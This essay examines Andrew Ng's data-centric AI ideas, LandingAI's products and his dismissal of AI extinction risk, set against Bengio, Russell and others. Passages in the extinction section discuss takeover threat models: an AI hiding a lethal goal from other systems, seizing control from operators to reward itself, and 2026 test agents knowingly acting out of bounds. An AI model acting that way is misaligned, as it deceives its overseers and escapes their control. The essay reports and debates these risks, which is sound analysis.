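Much of the work of preparing data for language models consists of discarding text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built *DataComp-LM*, a contest in which entrants compete only on their data, as they did in Ng's 2021 contest. The pool was 240 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from the web. The organisers' best filter was a simple classifier trained to distinguish helpful explanations and answers from ordinary web pages, and they kept only the top-scoring tenth. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the remaining text scored 64% on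 MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was 6.6 points better than the previous best model built on open data, with 40% less computing power. Human ratings of page quality were of little use in finding the text that trained better models, which is awkward for Ng's approach because it relies on human experts to say what good data looks like.

Fine-tuning is a closer parallel to the fifty images. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with worked solutions written by Google's Gemini. They dropped badly formatted items and questions that two existing models could answer. From the rest, they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of the set.

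Before fine-tuning, the model solved 84.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Fine-tuning on a random thousand examples raised this to 90.6%, compared with 93.0% for the chosen thousand and 92.8% for all 59,000. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, the model solved 8 before fine-tuning, 11 after training on the random thousand, 15 after the chosen thousand and 16 after the full set. Training on the chosen thousand took about 7 hours of processor time, compared with 394 for the full set.

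Training on a carefully selected set roughly matched training on one 59 times larger, much as Ng would have predicted. But a thousand randomly chosen examples produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement on MATH500, and on AIME, the results from the random and selected sets differed by only four problems.

The main objection is that such small sets teach the model very little and mostly draw out what it learned in pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed this in *LIMA* (2023), after 1,000 examples proved enough to turn a raw language model into a capable assistant. The best evidence comes from *LIMO* (2025), by Ye, Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 817 selected mathematics problems and reached 57.1% on AIME 2024. When they gave the same examples to the previous generation of Qwen, a model of the same size with much less pretraining, it reached only about 10%, so the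 data cannot account for the gap. Moreover, the worked solutions in *s1* came from a large model.

Two later results narrow the claim further. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller relative of the *s1* model the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed more than half of the problems word for word, but none from a test published after the model's release. Its pretraining data had evidently included the MATH500 questions, so some of what fine-tuning drew out may have been memory. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning kept improving as they enlarged the fine-tuning set to 1.2 million examples. Choosing good sources of questions helped, but filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference. A lab can therefore start with a thousand good examples, but one that wants the best model will still collect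 many more.

Ng was right that engineering data would become a discipline of its own. But companies that train very large models practise it on the largest scale, and their customers benefit without engineering any data themselves. In 2022, Ng expected the customers to do that work.

### What Landing AI sells now

His own company, LandingAI, has moved in the same direction. It now presents itself as a document business, and its main product, Agentic Document Extraction, turns forms, reports and scans into structured data. Ng is executive chairman, and Dan Maloney is chief executive. In *How to Liberate Data From Large, Complex PDFs*, a letter to readers, Ng recommends the product to developers in finance, healthcare, logistics and law. According to the letter's summary, it can produce results with as few as three lines of code.

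The product runs on a model the company has already trained. TechIntelPro's *LandingAI Upgrades ADE with DPT-2 for Document AI* (2025) describes the September 2025 version, the Document Pre-trained Transformer-2, as better at tables without gridlines, scans taken at an angle and embedded signatures. A bank and a hospital can send their paperwork to the same model, whereas in 2022 Ng expected hospitals, like factories, to need models of their own.

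In March 2026 LandingAI still offered its older product, LandingLens, to customers who wanted to train models on their own pictures. Its client list includes manufacturers such as Foxconn and Toyota and banks such as Barclays and Morgan Stanley, but does not show which product each of them buys.

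## What Ng has said about human-level AI and extinction, up to December 2026

Extinction never came up in the IEEE Spectrum interview. Ng has given his views on it and on human-level AI elsewhere, since at least 2015. His conclusion has hardly changed in that time, but he now expects human-level AI to take decades rather than centuries.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Early in 2015 a reporter asked Ng, then at Baidu, about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out the human race. Ng said he didn't work on evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may settle Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and crowding and pollution may then kill many of them, but nobody can do anything useful about it today. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the whole exchange, and Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) listed it on 27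 February.

Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to a committee that studies killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it." *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* includes a Quora answer in which Ng added that people had not even landed on Mars yet.

The comparison depends on a long delay. Ng granted in 2015 that some AI might turn evil one day, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years, and he gave the same range for general intelligence in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*. His technical reason was that systems translating between English and Chinese had read more parallel text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet were far worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly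 different ideas. The example shows that machines learned less from each sentence, but not how good they could become with more text and larger networks. Ng's own 2010 proposal to Google had suggested that such growth might lead to AGI.

Strickland co-wrote IEEE Spectrum's 2023 scorecard of 22 experts' opinions on the subject. According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, eight thought language models could lead to AGI and four thought AGI could bring catastrophe.

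### One in ten million

On 6 December 2023 Ng took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk, hosted by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three other senators. He explains his position most fully in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

Ng wrote that he had talked with many of the leading people who worry about extinction and still saw no plausible way for AI to cause it. He thought most of their arguments amounted to "it could happen". He could not prove that it won't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy us. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain that people overestimate the chance of a vivid disaster, such as a tsunami, because being asked about it makes them picture it. Polling AI scientists would not remove this error if they share it. Ng proposed instead to list the steps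 a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities.

His worked example was an AI takeover that ends in extinction within 100 years.

| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 0.1% | Today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm |
| Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and stop it | Under 1% | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks |
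| It gains the means to kill everyone | Under 1% | Nuclear weapons and similar tools have safeguards |

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Ng added that if the risk stayed the same in every century, extinction from this cause would take about a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

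Multiplying the estimates works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A system with the goal of killing everyone would have reason to hide that goal. If it could hide it from every other leading system, it would probably be unusually good at obtaining weapons, or at persuading people to use them. The later estimates should therefore be higher than they would be for an ordinary system. If all three of Ng's figures are ten times too low, the risk is a thousand times higher than their product, or one in 10,000.

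Ng's reason for the 0.1% estimate also concerns the systems of 2023, while the estimate runs to 2123. The estimate covers only one route to extinction, and Ng wanted separate studies of other scenarios. Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026), however, presents it as Ng's odds of AI causing extinction by any route. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. This applies to Ng's estimate as much as to the far higher ones that some AI researchers give.

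### Bengio and Russell at the same forum

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, told the forum that catastrophe was "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, accepted that nobody can be very confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. But he disagreed with Ng about what training achieves. He argued that developers reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour but cannot yet verify which goals the system learns as a result. A capable system might treat the reward as its goal and take control from its operators so that it can reward itself.

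*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) made a similar point about language models. Because they learn to imitate people, they may absorb human goals, and nobody can tell which goals they absorb or when those goals might become active. Ng's estimate relies on AI systems knowing what people want, but a system can know a rule and still break it. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, reported that some of the AI agents that acted beyond their developers' intent in tests during 2026 had recognised that they were out of bounds.

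Bengio shared Ng's hope that other AI systems could help stop a rogue one, but he thought this would require planning. He proposed several publicly funded, non-profit AI labs in different democracies, so that if one lost control of its system, the others could help defend against it. Russell noted that an AI system needs no body or built-in weapons to do harm, since it can already send email, order synthetic DNA and hire people.

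Ng's last step requires killing every human being, and none of this makes that easy. Bengio's "catastrophic outcomes" include much that falls short of extinction, such as an AI-assisted seizure of power, so the two men's estimates differ partly because they were estimating different things.

Ng also disagreed with Bengio and Russell about who has the burden of proof. Bengio and Russell wanted developers to show that a powerful system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must do with new medicines. Bengio would have required this even before full training. Ng expected people who warn of a catastrophe to explain how it would happen. Since neither side can prove its case, a government's decision about who has the burden of proof may matter more than its estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

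Ng compared asking a chatbot for help with biological weapons to asking it how to win an Olympic medal. The advice may be sensible, but the work remains very hard. He suggested there would be an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could make a dangerous organism. That assumes cures are no harder to make than weapons. Russell cited researchers who had easily repurposed a drug-discovery system to propose thousands of new toxic compounds, although someone would still have had to make them.

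### Regulating motors

Ng supported some regulation in his statement. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and wanted governments to regulate what people do with it. He said medical devices should be safe and lending software fair, and that the rules should be stricter for products with more users. He asked Congress to make large platforms share information with government agencies, academics and journalists. He also wanted more money for agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out which catastrophes are realistic.

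He objected to rules based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it, such as those in a White House executive order from that autumn. He compared models to motors. A 100-horsepower motor can drive a car and a 2-horsepower motor can run a blender, but either could go into an armed drone or a bioweapons lab, and governments regulate the drone and the lab rather than the motors.

Bengio answered that regulators have to act before anyone knows what a new model can do. They can measure computing power in advance, and the most capable systems have needed a great deal of it. A threshold also exempts smaller developers, which Ng wanted too. Horsepower is a poor comparison in one respect, because a bigger motor only produces more force, while bigger models have gained new abilities. Bengio pointed out that GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, while similar but larger systems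 were writing software four years later.

Ng's objection grows stronger over time. By the previous section's estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell four- to eightfold a year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold with 1/64 to 1/512 of the computing power. Bengio expected regulators to keep adjusting the threshold, which would mean lowering it until it covered many more developers.

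### From centuries to decades

In November 2025 Ng still called AGI distant, but gave a different reason. In NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, he said developers' training recipes were too complex and manual to reach AGI by themselves, and that preparing the data took far more work than people realised. This fits his data-centric view and is compatible with his 2022 belief that scaling had further to go. He also backed new laws in California and New York that require large AI developers to be more open, much as he had urged in 2023.

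Four months later he said AGI was decades away (Fast Company, *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away*, 2026). That is well within the lifetime of today's students, so the comparison with Mars now fits less well. Russell had told the Senate forum that it was far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

In August 2026 Ng shared a stage in Las Vegas with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet. In *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, Buntz (2026) reports that Ng thought people would keep a fundamental advantage because they have so much context from decades of conversations, everything they have seen, and a deep understanding of their own businesses. He saw no plausible way for AI to close this gap "for many decades". His example was brainstorming, where a model may offer one or two decent ideas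 among several ridiculous ones.

Some of that advantage comes from information that models have not been given, such as recordings of a company's meetings, which the company could provide quickly. Judgement that people have never written down would be harder to provide. Ng did not distinguish between the two, so it is unclear which he expected to remain an advantage for decades.

At the same event, Ng accused leading labs of spreading fear to get laws against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Li also complained about "science fiction" in the debate, but thought open versus closed models was a false choice. Hinton said there was a lot to worry about, and cited a new kind of computer worm, built cheaply by researchers in Toronto, that looks for a new security flaw instead of reusing the same one. Ng had argued in 2023 that making flaws easier to find favours defenders,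 who can repair them, unless the attacker has much better AI. But a worm that keeps finding new flaws leaves defenders less time for repairs.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and other major developers backed the call, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. On 17 September, Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Constantin found that the posts that followed Coxon's resignation were imitating it and that there was no sign of coordination.

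Ng's letter in the October newsletter was milder. He wrote that AI's power gives its developers "real problems to solve", and that people have long used fear to win publicity or influence investors and politicians. An unsigned article in the same issue argued for better software engineering and safety practices rather than a pause in development.

Ng's November letter, in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, paid tribute to the departing head of Nvidia and did not discuss a slowdown. The labs' proposals became more specific that month. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to coordinate a slowdown. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and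 Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up. Ng's argument about motors would also count against perplexity limits, since they would restrict the technology whatever its use.

### Do the warnings serve the labs?

Ng told the Senat​e that large companies hype fear to get licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that non-profits raise money by fighting imaginary dangers and that individuals earn speaking fees, but he acknowledged that some people's worries are sincere.

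Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Ten percent is a million times Ng's figure, though the survey question was much broader than his scenario. Ng could also answer that the respondents overrated a vivid danger, as Kahneman's work would predict, but that mistake would not make them self-interested.

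Alexander also cites particular people as evidence. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked under Ng at Baidu. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. Alexander goes further and calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", but the evidence does not establish that. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the safety rules that hurt competitors most. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The concern therefore extends well beyond chief executives, but the signatories still work in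 the industry.

Ng was right that restrictions on open models were a real prospect. Bengio wanted a regulator to decide whether developers could release the most powerful ones, and Russell wanted every copy to contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. But both men are academics, so they were probably not trying to protect a market. Hinton objected in August that industries usually spend their money resisting regulation.

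Ng has interests of his own. His new company, LearnVector, has a $100 million investment from Coursera, and its home page opens with his statement that he believes "the opposite" of the conventional wisdom that AI will replace people. Neither side's motives show whether the warnings are true.

### Do the advances in mathematics shorten the wait?

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents settled whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Each problem carried a $1 million prize and had gone unsolved for generations.

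These results weaken any claim that present methods can only recombine what people already know. They do less damage to Ng's argument about context, because mathematics offers two advantages that running a factory or treating a patient does not. Nearly all the context a mathematical problem needs is written down, and a computer can check a formal proof, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting it right.

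Economic evidence also supported Ng, at least early in the year. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC that Fast Company cites, 56% of 4,454 chief executives reported that AI had neither raised revenue nor cut costs in the previous 12 months. Buntz cites a Gallup study from the first quarter of 2026 in which 1% of unemployed people who had been laid off blamed AI or automation. Even Mowshowitz (2026), who expects very rapid progress, found it uneven, judging in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. However, adoption usually lags behind ability, so low figures for AI's effect on jobs and profits are weak evidence of how soon AGI might arrive.

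Progress in automating AI research may be a better test. In 2025, Ng expected a long wait for human-level AI because people had to do so much of the training work by hand. The employees' statement of July 2026 says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, AI systems will take over much of that manual work, and Ng's reason will no longer apply. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not.

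Mowshowitz thinks AI capable of overthrowing governments might come just as soon. Paul Christiano warned about these possibilities on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that November. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on making AI do what people intend. Alexander notes that Christiano had earlier put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at "50/50".

Overthrowing a government might not require AGI. Bengio told the Senate forum that an AI system able to design a lethal, highly transmissible virus would be very dangerous even if it struggled with other tasks. So Christiano could be right about the danger even if Ng is right that machines will lack people's understanding of their own businesses for decades.
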